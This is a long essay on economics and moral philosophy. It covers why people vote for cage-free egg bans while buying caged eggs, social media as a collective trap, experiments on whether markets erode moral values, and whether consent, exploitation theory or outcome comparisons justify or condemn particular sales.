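In 2008, 63 percent of California's voters supported a ban on small cages for egg-laying hens. The agricultural economist Jayson Lusk notes in *Why don't people vote like they shop?* that 90 to 95 percent of the eggs Californians were buying came from such cages. Ten years later, 61 percent voted for Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from hens in any kind of cage. At the time, cage-free eggs still made up only 14 percent of the eggs Californians ate.

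Lusk asked members of the public what could explain the 2008 result. The most common suggestion, from 27 percent, was that shoppers had not realized their eggs came from caged hens. Another 14 percent mentioned the price of cage-free eggs. Only 8 percent gave something like Sagoff's distinction between citizens and consumers. (Almost half had no explanation.)

*An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) then tested some of these explanations with real food and real money. Participants could buy a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper cookie made with eggs from caged hens, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted, in groups of about five or about fifty, on whether to ban the cheaper cookie. If the ban passed, everyone in the group had to choose again from the remaining options.

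About 80 percent of the people who had chosen a snack with caged eggs voted to ban such snacks, so the gap is not due only to votes from vegans, who never buy eggs. But the labels in this version of the experiment were not especially clear, and some of those voters may not have noticed which eggs were in their snack. Other participants received clear information about the eggs in each snack. *Why don't we vote like we shop?*, by Lusk, reports that even then the share of people voting for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of snacks. Ignorance therefore seems to explain only part of the gap.

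### What a ban buys

Suppose a carton of cage-free eggs costs $1 more than a carton from caged hens. A shopper would pay 30 cents to have one fewer carton come from caged hens, no matter who buys it. Nine other people buy eggs from caged hens.

Switching to cage-free eggs would cost her $1, and preventing one caged carton is worth only 30 cents to her, so she buys the caged eggs. A ban would also cost her $1, but it would eliminate ten caged cartons, her own and the nine others. That is worth $3 to her, so the ban would leave her $2 better off. Her preferences are the same when she shops and when she votes, but she chooses differently because the ban would prevent ten times as many caged cartons for the same $1.

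Vukina and colleagues use a model of this kind. Let *d* be the amount by which a shopper minds each caged carton, *P* the extra price of cage-free eggs, and *n* the number of other people who buy caged eggs. She buys cage-free eggs if *d* is more than *P*. If she buys caged eggs, there are *n* + 1 caged cartons for her to mind, and a ban would remove them all at a cost to her of *P*. She therefore gains from a ban if:

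*d* > *P* / (*n* + 1)

Suppose ten people would each buy a carton of caged eggs, and cage-free eggs cost $1 more. Someone who switches alone pays $1 to prevent one caged carton, so only people who value preventing a carton at more than $1 will switch. Under a ban, each person also pays $1 more, but the ban prevents all ten caged cartons, so everyone who values preventing a carton at more than 10 cents gains.

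| Minds each caged carton by | Buys | Effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Caged | −$1.00 |
| 5 cents | Caged | −$0.50 |
| 30 cents | Caged | +$2.00 |
| $1.50 | Cage-free | +$13.50 |

The last shopper gains so much because she already pays for cage-free eggs, so the ban changes what the other nine people buy at no extra cost to her. If all ten people bought caged eggs, and each minded every caged purchase by 30 cents, a ban would make each of them $2 better off. Yet someone looking only at their purchases would conclude that none of them thought it worth $1 to keep hens out of cages.

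The real numbers are more extreme. In 2018, cage-free eggs cost an average of $1.37 more per dozen in California, where people ate about 25 dozen eggs each that year. By switching to cage-free eggs, a shopper could have taken 300 eggs a year out of the caged system for about $34. At the same prices, a ban would have cost her the same $34 but applied to about 10 billion eggs. It is not hypocritical to think that the ban is worth $34 and switching alone is not, just as it is not hypocritical to vote for a tax increase without donating to the government.

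This explanation is compatible with one shopper's purchases making a difference. In the model, her carton counts as a whole carton, as it roughly would on Kagan's argument about expected effects, but that is much less than everyone's cartons put together.

The model shows only that someone who votes for a ban and buys caged eggs can be consistent. If she thinks that buying them is wrong, and not just that fewer caged hens would be better, she is acting against her own judgment, like the ivory collector. The model also counts the hens' welfare only to the extent that shoppers care about it. If nobody cared, the model would count a ban as a pure loss, however much the hens suffered.

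### Testing the explanation

Vukina and colleagues compared votes on Proposition 12 with egg sales in 18,837 precincts and found an average gap of 47 percentage points between the two. As the model predicts, the gap was larger where cage-free eggs cost more relative to caged ones. It was smaller where more voters had registered with right-leaning parties, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the share of people who do not care about the hens.

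The sizes of these effects give this explanation less support. An increase of one standard deviation in the price difference was associated with a gap only about 1 percentage point larger, while the same increase in right-leaning registration was associated with a gap about 11 points smaller. (Vukina and colleagues write 0.11 percentage points, but they measure the gap as a fraction, so 0.11 means 11 points.) Conservative precincts would probably have given the ban fewer votes whatever the reason for the gap, so the larger effect does little to favor this explanation over others.

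The cookie experiment counts against the explanation more directly. A ban affects more cookies in a group of fifty than in a group of five, so more people should support it. If the premium were $1 and everyone else bought the cheaper cookie, someone would have to mind each cheaper cookie by 20 cents to support a ban in the group of five, but by only 2 cents in the group of fifty. But the gap between votes and purchases was larger in the small groups. If few people fell between those two amounts, group size might make no difference, but that would not explain a larger gap in the small groups. The explanation may still work for eggs, where a purchase affects one household's cartons and a vote affects a whole state's, but Lusk concludes that there is still no good explanation for the gap.

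One possibility that remains is Marglin's, that people really do have different preferences when they shop and when they vote.

Lusk says his colleague Glynn Tonsor complains that these bans are unfunded mandates, because voters require egg farmers to use more expensive methods that shoppers have not been willing to pay for. In the experiment, depending on the version, 22 to 43 percent of people who had bought a cookie bought nothing after the ban. Vukina and colleagues assume that everyone keeps buying eggs, so their model leaves out losses like these. That assumption is more reasonable for eggs than for cookies, but a ban can still hurt people who don't care about hens and can barely afford eggs.

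### Wishing that TikTok would go away

People who vote against caged eggs are mostly concerned about the hens, but many TikTok and Instagram users would like to be rid of the platforms for their own benefit.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, studied this with more than 1,000 American college students. Because the platforms are free, the researchers measured willingness to accept, by asking students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate an account for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They told students that a computer would draw an offer at random, and that a student selected for the study would get the offer only if it was at least as much as the student had asked for, so anyone who exaggerated risked missing a deal they wanted.

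The researchers then asked how much money each student would need to quit if all the other participating students at the university received offers too. Finally, students chose between having all participating students quit, including themselves, and leaving things as they were. Those who wanted everyone to quit then said whether they would still choose that if they could get, for example, $50 for leaving things as they were. If everyone quit, the other students would receive just enough money to make up for losing their accounts.

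Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, give the following results for people who used each platform.

| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment needed if others also get offers to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would give up to have everyone quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay to have everyone quit | 60% | 46% |
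| Share who would prefer a world without the platform | 33% | 57% |

(Some people still quote $59, $28 and 64 percent for TikTok. Those figures come from an earlier draft, which the Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* summarizes.)

By the usual measure, four weeks of TikTok are worth $55 to the average user in the study. This measure compares using TikTok with being the only person who has given it up. Compared with a campus where everyone has quit, using TikTok is worth −$24 to the average user. Being the only one to quit is therefore $79 ($55 + $24) worse than everyone quitting. The average user would pay to avoid being left out, but would be better off if everyone on campus quit.

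The difference matters when we add up benefits. If we asked 1,000 such users how much they would need to be paid to quit alone, and added up their answers, TikTok would seem to be worth $55,000 to them. Yet together they would pay $24,000 to have everyone quit. Each answer is accurate about what that person would lose by quitting alone, but the sum does not measure what they would all lose if TikTok disappeared.

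Bursztyn and colleagues call a product like this a trap. People downstream from a factory cannot protect themselves by polluting too, but a student who feels left out can open an account, as Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues (2026) explain in *Non-User Externalities*. This makes things worse for the students who still do not have one, and some of them join as well. Among users who said they would prefer a world without the platform, 76 percent on Instagram and 40 percent on TikTok said they stayed partly for fear of missing out.

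Friends could agree to quit TikTok together, but the agreement might be hard to keep. The average user still wanted $39 to quit when other students were getting offers to leave too. Each student might therefore be tempted to return while the others stayed off, even if they would all prefer that nobody returned.

### Other reasons for wanting everyone to quit

Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment with map apps to test whether students just dislike technology companies or are tired of seeing people stare at their phones. Only 5 percent of respondents wanted to live in a world without map apps, and the average user would have had to be paid to agree to everyone losing them. The students did value the apps less when everyone would have to give them up, so a general dislike of technology may explain part of the result for social media, but it cannot easily explain why the value of TikTok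 and Instagram fell below zero.

Addiction may be another part of the explanation, but it does not by itself explain why someone would want $55 to quit alone and also pay to have everyone quit. A student who only wanted help to stop could have asked for little or nothing in the first question, which offered money for staying off, with checks on whether they did. Among users who wished their platform did not exist, 33 percent on TikTok and 11 percent on Instagram mentioned addiction or poor self-control.

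Students could give negative values when asked about everyone quitting, but not when asked about quitting alone. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore recalculated the averages for quitting alone as if every student who would do so for nothing had valued their account at −$210. The averages were still positive, at $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram, so the difference between the questions does not explain the change of sign.

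A bigger worry is that only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part in the deactivation study. People who love a platform are probably less willing to risk losing it for a month. Among Instagram users who refused, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. The difference is substantial, but even among those who refused, many use a platform they wish did not exist.

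No campus quit, either. Bursztyn and colleagues said they would run the large study if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, but they never recruited that many. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of success at about 45 percent on average, so they had some reason to answer carefully. The researchers acknowledge that this approach may come close to deception.

The results are also mixed. Most TikTok users in the study would pay for everyone to quit for four weeks, but only a third would prefer a world without TikTok. Perhaps some of them want a break from TikTok rather than an end to it. The median Instagram user would have needed a small payment to agree to everyone quitting, but users would have paid for it on average because a minority strongly wanted Instagram gone. About half of the students therefore did not want everyone to quit Instagram.

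The trap may extend beyond social media. In a separate survey of 500 Americans, 44 percent of people who owned a luxury brand said they would prefer a world without it, and 91 percent of iPhone owners would have preferred a new model every two years instead of every year. Respondents did not have to give up anything for their answers. *Non-User Externalities* reports a survey of 25 product markets, in which products commonly made life worse for people who did not have them.

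Bursztyn and colleagues recommend restricting features that make it costly to stay off a platform, such as hiding comments from people without accounts. They are more doubtful about broad bans for adults, because many users benefit. (Some of them have also founded a company, Nomo, that organizes collective breaks from social media, which gives them an interest in the subject.)

A student who would rather everyone quit TikTok doesn't necessarily think the app is immoral. But her daily use doesn't show that she approves of it, or even that she is better off because it exists.

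### A mouse for ten euros

The students' preferences depend on what other people do. Some economists have suggested that markets even make people act against values they would respect if they were deciding alone.

The best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Armin Falk and Nora Szech published in 2013. According to the instructions in Econlib's *Of Mice and Men* (2013), each participant was responsible for a healthy young mouse that could expect to live about two years. They could save it or take €10 and let the researchers kill it. The choice was real, since the mice were left over from animal research and would otherwise have died. The researchers bought and looked after the ones that participants saved.

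When people decided alone, 46 percent took the money. In another version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. Among the sellers, 72 percent were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market with nine sellers and seven buyers, the figure was 76 percent, according to the Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm*.

Falk and Szech thought that traders could share the guilt, and could tell themselves that if they did not trade, someone else would. For goods with no moral significance, they found only small differences between markets and individual decisions. Szech explains in *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013) that people trading such goods have no guilt to share. In the larger market, the excuse that someone else would trade may sometimes have been correct. With only seven buyers,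 at most seven of the nine mice could die, so a seller who refused to trade might only have changed which mouse died.

If this explanation is right, a purchase is an even worse guide to a buyer's moral views than the egg votes suggest. But people who decided alone did so once, while those in the market traded for ten rounds. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, suspected the number of rounds might matter more than the market. They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs, enough to pay for an operation for a leprosy patient in India. The donation went ahead only if participants turned down the chance to split 20 francs. The table shows how many were willing to cancel it for 10 francs or less.

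| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Individual decision | 41% | 69% |
| Bargaining with a partner | 42% | 75% |

When the number of rounds is the same, generosity does not differ significantly between bargaining and deciding alone. The market seems to make people much less generous if we compare only the top left and bottom right figures, as in Falk and Szech's design.

Repetition has this effect partly because of how the researchers classified people. Following Falk and Szech, they counted anyone who took 10 francs or less in any of the ten rounds as willing to do so. When they used each person's median answer instead, about 57 percent were willing, both with and without a market. Many people seem to have been generous in some rounds and less so in others. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people who have done the right thing once may feel entitled to take the money next time.

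This is a partial defense of markets, but it doesn't help a seller who treats sales as approval. Because people buy eggs repeatedly, a shopper with scruples might buy cage-free eggs one week and caged ones the next. A company that counts everyone who has ever bought its product as a supporter would include her.

Bartling and colleagues also asked 62 other people to predict how most participants in their session would rate taking 20 francs and leaving the charity with nothing. All but one expected them to call it inappropriate. Yet in the one-round versions, between 56 and 62 percent of participants were willing to cancel the donation for some amount up to 20 francs. Many of them probably knew that others would disapprove, and perhaps disapproved themselves. But the predictions came from a different group of people, and some of those who took the money may have disagreed with the common view.

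### When buyers pay for their scruples

People sometimes act on moral concerns in markets. In *Do Markets Erode Social Responsibility?*, Bartling, Weber and Yao (2015) set up a laboratory market in which the cheapest way to make a product harmed a third party and a more expensive way reduced the harm. In Switzerland, many buyers and firms kept choosing the less harmful product even though it cost more.

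This suggests reading the two kinds of purchase differently. If someone pays extra for a responsible product that is otherwise no better, she probably thinks avoiding the harm is worthwhile. If she buys the cheaper product, we learn only that she would not pay the difference, which she may have needed for something else. In another experiment, Bartling, Valero and Weber found that giving consumers more income increased the share of responsible products they bought. The extra money presumably did not change their moral views.

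*Competition and moral behavior* (Huber, Dreber and colleagues, 2023) is the most extensive study of the wider question of whether competition affects moral behavior. 45 research teams each designed an experiment, measuring behavior such as cheating and donating to charity, and 18,123 people took part. On average, competition made moral behavior slightly worse, by about 0.085 standard deviations.

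The results also varied widely across designs, by more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect had a standard deviation of about 0.17 to 0.19 across designs, roughly twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behavior in about three designs out of ten. The results with the mice or the leprosy patients are therefore weak evidence for a general conclusion about markets.

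### Students, surveys and cheap votes

Many of these experiments used students, who may differ from other people in ways that affect the results. College students probably worry more than older people about what they are missing on Instagram, as Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge. The egg figures do not have this problem, since they come from statewide votes and sales.

Hypothetical answers are less reliable than choices that require people to give something up. Lai and Yue, cited by Vukina and colleagues, found that people seemed willing to pay significantly more for cage-free and pasture-raised eggs in experiments than their shop purchases suggested. The students may also have overstated their wish for a world without Instagram, though their answers correlated strongly with what they would give up to have everyone quit.

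Votes are real choices, but a single vote barely changes what the voter can expect to pay. Suppose a Californian expected a ban to add $34 a year to her grocery bill and had a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result. Her expected cost of voting yes would be far less than a cent. She could vote for the ban because it made her feel kind, without asking whether she would pay $34 a year for it. A large majority therefore doesn't show that people care a great deal.

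In the cookie experiment, though, the gap was larger in groups of five than in groups of fifty. It should have been smaller if people voted for bans only because one vote was unlikely to matter, since a voter in a group of five has a fair chance of deciding the result and having to pay for a more expensive cookie a few minutes later.

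## Testing whether consent makes the sale permissible

People can consent to a purchase they think is wrong. A shopper may vote against caged eggs and then buy a carton of them, and a collector may agree to a dealer's price for ivory while believing it is wrong to buy it. So a seller who cannot show that his customers benefit or approve may take the third route and argue that he did nothing wrong because they consented.

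On this defense, consent can make a sale permissible even if the sale improves nothing. In his debate with Hanson, Caplan said it would be wrong to walk over and punch Hanson, but fine if Hanson had agreed to box. The punch may hurt just as much in the ring, but Hanson has given up his claim not to be hit.

### Whose claims consent can waive

Hanson's agreement to box covers punches during the match, but not a blow with a chair or a punch after the final bell. It also covers only Hanson, so if Caplan leans over the ropes and hits someone in the front row, he can't defend himself by saying that both boxers agreed to fight.

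*Choice, Consent, and Cycling* describes the generally accepted view that a wrong stops being a wrong if the victim consents, so that what would have been battery becomes surgery, sport or massage. But consent does not count if it results from coercion or deception, if the person is not competent to give it, or if the agreement would injure a third party.

In an ordinary sale, the buyer gives up her claim to $80 and the seller gives up his claim to the bottle of weedkiller. If she later enjoys a perfect lawn less than she expected, she has no complaint against him. But if he told her that the weedkiller kills moss and it doesn't, she can complain, because he didn't sell her what she agreed to buy.

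It is harder to say when an agreement is free. Satz points out in *What Do Markets Do?* that "voluntary" cannot mean "unconstrained", because everyone acts within limits. She assumes that in a market exchange both parties are entitled to what they trade, can refuse the offer, and can look for a better deal elsewhere. The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski require less. In *Are There Some Things Money Should Not Buy?* (2016), the opening chapter of their book *Markets Without Limits*, they call an exchange voluntary if nobody coerces anyone, though they recognize that circumstances can pressure someone into working in a sweatshop.

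Having no acceptable alternative does not by itself invalidate consent. A patient who will die without an operation can still validly consent to it. If desperation made consent worthless, surgeons could not rely on the agreement of the people who most need them. A robber who offers to spare someone's life for $80 is different because his victim already has a right not to be killed, and the robber is charging him for respecting it.

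The gardener and the shop may agree freely, but they cannot waive the claims of the 55 households downstream, who each lose $1 when her weedkiller runs into their water. The households could waive those claims, perhaps in return for payment. Until they do, the sale lacks their consent, even if it is efficient.

We cannot require everyone's consent to everything that affects them, though. Caplan noted that everyone in the debate hall was breathing carbon dioxide onto other people without permission. He therefore says only that violating people's liberty is "normally" wrong, and he accepts that a good enough reason can justify it. Needing to breathe to stay alive is a good reason, but he thinks "most of us want to rob them" is an embarrassingly bad one. So the seller might still be able to justify the run-off, but he would have to explain why the weedkiller matters enough to impose the run-off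 on other people, and his customer's consent doesn't explain that.

### Consent in advance

Posner tried to show that people outside a deal have, in a sense, agreed to it too. In *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm in Common Law Adjudication* (1980), he compared efficient rules to a lottery. If nobody cheated you or forced you to buy a ticket, you can't complain that you never agreed to lose, because you accepted that risk for a chance of winning. Posner thought people similarly consent to rules that will sometimes hurt them but that they expect to gain from.

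Posner's main example was car accidents. Suppose the law can make drivers pay either for every injury they cause or only for injuries they cause carelessly. Under the second rule, drivers need less insurance against being sued but more insurance against being hurt by a careful driver. If the two kinds of insurance together cost each driver $1,000 a year under the first rule and $900 under the second, the second rule saves every driver $100 a year. A driver later injured by a careful motorist gets nothing from that motorist, but Posner would say that the lower premiums had already compensated the driver for that risk.

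Dworkin (1980), in *Why Efficiency?*, and the legal philosopher Jules Coleman replied that a rule can be in someone's interest without their having agreed to it. Unlike the lottery player, who bought a ticket, the driver may never have heard of either rule. Suppose the poorer gardener has the last bottle of weedkiller and would sell it for anything over $70. If I take it from his shed while he is out and leave $85 in its place, I have given him a deal he would have accepted, but he can still object that I had no right to make it for him.

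Coleman objected to justifying a rule by inferring that rational people would have consented to it because it makes nobody worse off. This inference deduces their consent from their self-interest, so the consent adds nothing to the claim that the rule benefits them. Anyone who doubts that benefiting someone is enough to justify acting without their permission will still doubt it.

What people would have agreed to sometimes matters. Surgeons operate on unconscious patients because most would want it, and when a contract doesn't cover a problem, a court may ask what both sides would have chosen. But the unconscious patient cannot answer, and the parties to the contract did agree to deal with each other. Neither is true of the households downstream. If people actually agreed in advance to settle many disputes by efficiency, as Hanson thinks they could, then they would have consented.

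Posner's argument also depends on everyone expecting to gain, and some people don't. A pedestrian who has never owned a car gets none of the drivers' savings on liability insurance, but careful drivers can still run her over. According to Mises Daily's *Contra Law and Economics*, Posner acknowledged as a "less welcome implication" that very poor people count in his system only if someone with wealth cares about them. Anyone who knew they would be that poor would have good reason to reject the system.

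A more basic problem is that we can't tell whose consent a deal requires until we know who has which claims, and Posner wanted to use efficiency to decide that too. He argued that the law should give workers the right to their own labor because, if it gave that right to strangers, the workers would generally buy it back. Dworkin objected that whether they could afford to depends on what they owned in the first place. The economist Hans-Hermann Hoppe, quoted in Mises Daily, imagines that Henry Ford had become a Trappist monk instead of making cars. Society would have been poorer, so the goal of maximizing wealth seems to favor forcing him out of the monastery and into a factory. Posner could not even say that Ford would have agreed to this if he had nothing to gain from it, and even if he would have gained, his refusal should have settled the matter.

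Posner later stopped looking for a foundation of this kind. He wrote that we should ask how well cost-benefit analysis serves our goals, and not worry about whether it rests on any theory of value. That may be a sensible way to run a government agency, but it gives up the claim that the people who lose have consented.

### A bottle for $5,000

Suppose a farmer will lose a harvest worth $10,000 unless she sprays her field today, and the village shop has the only bottle of weedkiller within reach. It cost $60 to make and usually sells for $80, but the shopkeeper asks for $5,000. The farmer pays, understanding exactly what she is buying. The shopkeeper hasn't lied to her or threatened her, and none of the spray will reach a stream.

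The farmer is $5,000 better off than she would be without the bottle, and the shopkeeper is $4,940 better off. The sale is a Pareto improvement that both freely chose. Yet many people would say the shopkeeper treated her badly.

In the best-known account of such cases, the philosopher Alan Wertheimer held that to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, which is possible even when they agree and end up better off. On this view, the farmer's complaint is about how the farmer and the shopkeeper divided the surplus. Wertheimer suggested judging the fairness of the division by what the price would be in a competitive market, where neither side can profit from the other's special need. If there had been a second shop across the road, the shopkeeper could not have charged much more than $80.

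This standard gives a plausible answer for weedkiller but is less convincing when even a competitive market would leave one side with very little. If thousands of desperate people are looking for work, competition among employers may still produce a wage that barely feeds a family. Someone could reasonably think an employer who pays that wage is taking advantage of the workers.

Wertheimer also saw a difficulty for anyone who condemns the shopkeeper, which philosophers call the non-worseness claim. Applied to this case, the argument goes as follows:

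1. The shopkeeper would have done nothing wrong if he had closed for the day and sold the farmer nothing.
2. Selling her the bottle for $5,000 is better for her than selling her nothing. She agrees to it, and it harms nobody else.
3. If one act is permissible, and a second act is better for someone, with their consent, and worse for nobody, then the second act is not morally worse than the first.

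So selling her the bottle for $5,000 is permissible.

Matt Zwolinski uses this reasoning to defend charging very high prices after disasters. He finds it odd to condemn someone who sells expensive supplies to hurricane victims while excusing everyone who stayed home and did nothing for them. High prices also encourage people to bring in more supplies and discourage buyers from taking more than they need. The second effect helps less if a rich household will pay $50 for a spare bag of ice while a poor one cannot pay $50 for the bag it needs to keep insulin cold.

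Some critics deny the first premise. If the farmer were dying of thirst and the shopkeeper had plenty of water, he would have a duty to help her. Refusing to sell would be seriously wrong, so charging $5,000 could be no worse than refusing and still be wrong. Zwolinski's argument does not apply in such cases. But shopkeepers probably have no duty to rescue harvests, so this reply does not settle the weedkiller case.

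A deeper objection is that the third premise is false. The philosopher Joe Horton describes two children trapped in a collapsing building. You could save one or both, but either way the building would crush your arms. Most people think you may stay outside, because the sacrifice is so great. But if you go in and could save both children without sacrificing anything more, it seems clearly wrong to save only one. So staying outside is permissible and saving only one child is not, even though saving one is better for that child and no worse for the other.

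Losing your arms excuses you from going in, but it can't excuse you from saving the second child once you have accepted that loss. Similarly, the shopkeeper's wish for a day off may be a good reason to close the shop, but it can't be his reason for charging $5,000 once he has opened.

A defender of the shopkeeper can point out that the rescuer can save the second child without losing anything more, while the shopkeeper would give up $4,920 by selling the bottle for $80. So Horton's case refutes the general principle without showing that the shopkeeper acted wrongly. To show that, we would need to argue that he owes the farmer a reasonable price once he chooses to deal with her. For example, I might be free never to employ anyone, but still have to treat anyone I hire fairly.

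Jeremy Snyder objects to high prices after disasters because they can put necessities out of poor people's reach. He argues that sellers should care whether everyone has a fair chance of getting what they need. This is a serious concern for water and medicine. But keeping prices at their usual level can also leave poor people with nothing, if a shop sells out before they arrive.

The non-worseness claim is more plausible when it is about outcomes, because a sale can be wrong and still be better than no sale. If the shopkeeper would rather close than charge less than $5,000, everyone should hope that he sells, including people who think he is behaving badly. Similarly, if someone will not save both children, we should hope that he saves one rather than neither.

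### Satz's four marks of a noxious market

Satz notes in her chapter that an exchange can be noxious even if the market is not. This fits the $5,000 bottle, since we can object to that sale without objecting to other sales of weedkiller, most of which are fair. But she is mainly interested in markets that are objectionable as a whole.

Semrau (2017), in *A Mistake in the Commodification Debate*, explains that Satz looks for four features in a market. The market may do extreme harm to individuals, leaving their basic needs unmet. It may do extreme harm to society, as child labor does by producing adults too poorly educated to take a full part in public life. The people in it may have weak agency, because they lack important information or are children. Or some of them may be vulnerable, like people who must buy food during a famine and will agree to almost any terms. A market that scores highly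 on even one feature becomes a candidate for intervention. Satz's underlying concern is that markets should not prevent citizens from dealing with each other as equals.

A seller who cites his customers' consent answers only the worry about weak agency, and only if they were competent adults who knew what they were doing. They may still have been vulnerable, like the farmer, or the trade may have harmed them or society.

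Satz's example of prostitution shows how this can happen. She contrasts a desperate young streetwalker controlled by a pimp with an expensive Park Avenue call girl who chose the work from a range of decent alternatives and does not regret it. The second woman has clearly consented. But Satz argues that the market contributes to attitudes that lower the status of women in general, though she does not think selling sex is degrading in itself. If the market does have this effect, the call girl and her client cannot consent for the other women it harms, just as the gardener cannot consent for the people downstream. Whether it does is an empirical question, and the harm would be much harder to measure than the number of fish killed.

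Satz also argues that how markets work is a public concern, because they depend on laws of property and contract that everyone helps to maintain. She is replying to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who spoke of "capitalist acts between consenting adults" as if they were nobody else's business. Her argument gives citizens some say in which contracts their courts enforce, but it does not show that they should stop a sale simply because they dislike it.

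### What you may do for free

Brennan and Jaworski think critics such as Satz are wrong to blame markets, because markets do not make permissible acts wrong. In another chapter of their book, *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money*, they hold that if you may have something and give it away, you may also buy and sell it, except in special circumstances.

They agree that some things should not be for sale, but only because nobody should have them in the first place. For example, selling tickets to a dog fight is wrong if holding one is wrong. They also accept what they call incidental limits on selling things that are generally fine to sell. A man who promised his partner not to sell his vintage cameras should not sell one behind her back, and a shop should not sell a baseball bat to a man who says he will use it to beat his girlfriend to death. They think selling kidneys, votes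 and sex is permissible in the right circumstances, because it is permissible to donate a kidney, vote as someone asks, or have sex for free.

The thesis is useful in the case of weedkiller that poisons a stream. If the run-off makes it wrong to sell the weedkiller, it would also be wrong to give it away, because it would poison the stream whether or not anyone paid for it.

The shopkeeper could have given the farmer the bottle for nothing, so on Brennan and Jaworski's view he may sell it to her, but it doesn't follow that he may charge her whatever he likes. Brennan and Jaworski are two of the best-known defenders of markets, but in *What the Commodification Debate Is and Is Not About* they accept that people have a duty, other things being equal, not to exploit each other, and say that the law should not enforce certain unconscionable contracts. They also reject the view, which they attribute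 to many libertarians, that consent between adults is enough to make any exchange permissible.

They would say that the shopkeeper's price is a fault in how he sold the bottle, not in what he sold. In their view, a critic who cites exploitation to show that sex should never be for sale has to prove that every such sale wrongly exploits someone. That is a fair demand of someone who thinks selling sex is wrong by its nature, but Satz's case depends on how the market works in societies where women have less power than men. She could accept that the same market would be harmless elsewhere and still object to the one that exists. Someone deciding what to do about an actual market needs to know whether it does harm, but doesn't have to settle whether the harm comes from what people sell or how they sell it.

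Blackmail is a harder case for the thesis. Suppose a man knows that his colleague is having an affair. It is permissible for him to keep quiet for nothing and, in some circumstances, to tell the colleague's wife. But if he asks for $1,000 to keep quiet, he is a blackmailer, even though the colleague would gladly pay. Brennan and Jaworski could reply that the threat or the exploitation is wrong, not the sale of silence. They may be right, but the man makes the threat to get paid, so his demand for money is part of what makes his conduct wrong.

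### From wrong to banned

Suppose we decide that the shopkeeper did act wrongly. Should the law have stopped him from charging more than $80?

Under a price limit, the farmer gains $9,920 instead of $5,000 if the shopkeeper still sells her the bottle. If he closes the shop instead, she gains nothing and loses her harvest. A limit therefore helps her on average only if he is at least slightly more likely to sell than not. We can't work out how likely that is by deciding how wrong it is to charge $5,000.

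Semrau argues that both sides of the debate about markets examine the transactions in a market, decide whether those are acceptable, and conclude that the market should close or stay open. He thinks we should instead compare what happens if the market stays open with the best alternative available without it. On his view, nobody should recommend a ban that they expect to make things worse by their own values.

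Semrau's main practical example is the sale of kidneys. Researchers who studied sellers in Chennai, India, in 2002 found that most of them regretted it, that their health and work had suffered, and that they were no better off financially. Many people would conclude that a ban protects the poor, but Semrau argues that this depends on what the sellers would have done otherwise. People who sell kidneys often see it as their only way to survive, repay a debt or help a relative, and without that option they may turn to crime or dangerous work.

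Suppose we can measure a man's welfare in points. If he sells his kidney, he loses 10 points from pain and poor health and gains 6 from the money, so he ends up 4 points down. A ban would hurt him if it led him to take a dangerous job that left him 7 points down. If he instead carried on much as before, the ban would spare him the 4-point loss.

Semrau is right that the Chennai findings do not by themselves justify a ban. But his argument supports neither side, because he acknowledges that there is no evidence of what would-be sellers do when they cannot sell. The sellers' regret also deserves some weight, because they know what their other options were and many seem to think they chose badly. But the comparison so far leaves out the patients. Brennan and Jaworski reported that about 99,000 Americans were actively waiting for a kidney, and that over 3,000 had died waiting in the previous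 year. If paying donors would save many of those patients, a ban could be a mistake even if it protected sellers.

A market can also do harm when none of its transactions is wrong. In a case Semrau invents, everyone is happy until a market in apples makes them all much less happy. No single sale is wrong, yet we should close the market if we can. TikTok may be a milder, real example for the students who would pay to have everyone on campus quit, since nobody wrongs them by opening an account.

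Semrau presents the apples as an objection to Brennan and Jaworski, who can reasonably answer that they were mostly asking whether it is wrong to buy and sell things, not what the law should allow. They point out that someone can think it immoral to sell cocaine and still oppose prohibition because prohibition does more harm than good. They also invent a philosopher, G. A. Rothbard, who thinks that it is always wrong to sell anything and that nobody has the right to stop people from doing it.

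Some critics would also reject Semrau's comparison. Suppose that allowing a small slave market in one town would reduce slavery in the rest of the country. Someone who thinks a government must never license slavery might still refuse to allow the market, even though more people would remain enslaved. Semrau could reply that this puts the government's wish to avoid wrongdoing above the freedom of actual people. They disagree about whether rights are outcomes to promote or limits on what we may do, and evidence about markets can't resolve that. But a ban on most other sales, including those of kidneys and weedkiller, would be hard to defend if it left everyone it affected worse off.

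### Roth on repugnant transactions

The economist Alvin Roth won a Nobel Prize in 2012 for his work on redesigning markets, including those that match kidney donors with patients. In his 2026 book *Moral Economics*, he examines what he calls repugnant transactions. SIEPR's *Sex, drugs & surrogacy*, an article from his institute at Stanford, defines these as deals that all the parties are willing to make but that other people think should not be allowed for moral or religious reasons. His examples include prostitution, surrogacy, recreational drugs and assisted suicide.

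Roth compares the bans on selling drugs and on hiring killers. He says that selling drugs carries severe penalties and that more than 40 percent of federal prisoners are serving drug-related sentences, yet opioid overdoses still kill more than 100,000 people a year. By contrast, hired killers commit almost none of the roughly 20,000 murders a year. He explains the difference by saying that nobody wants to be murdered, while drug users want drugs and will find ways to get them.

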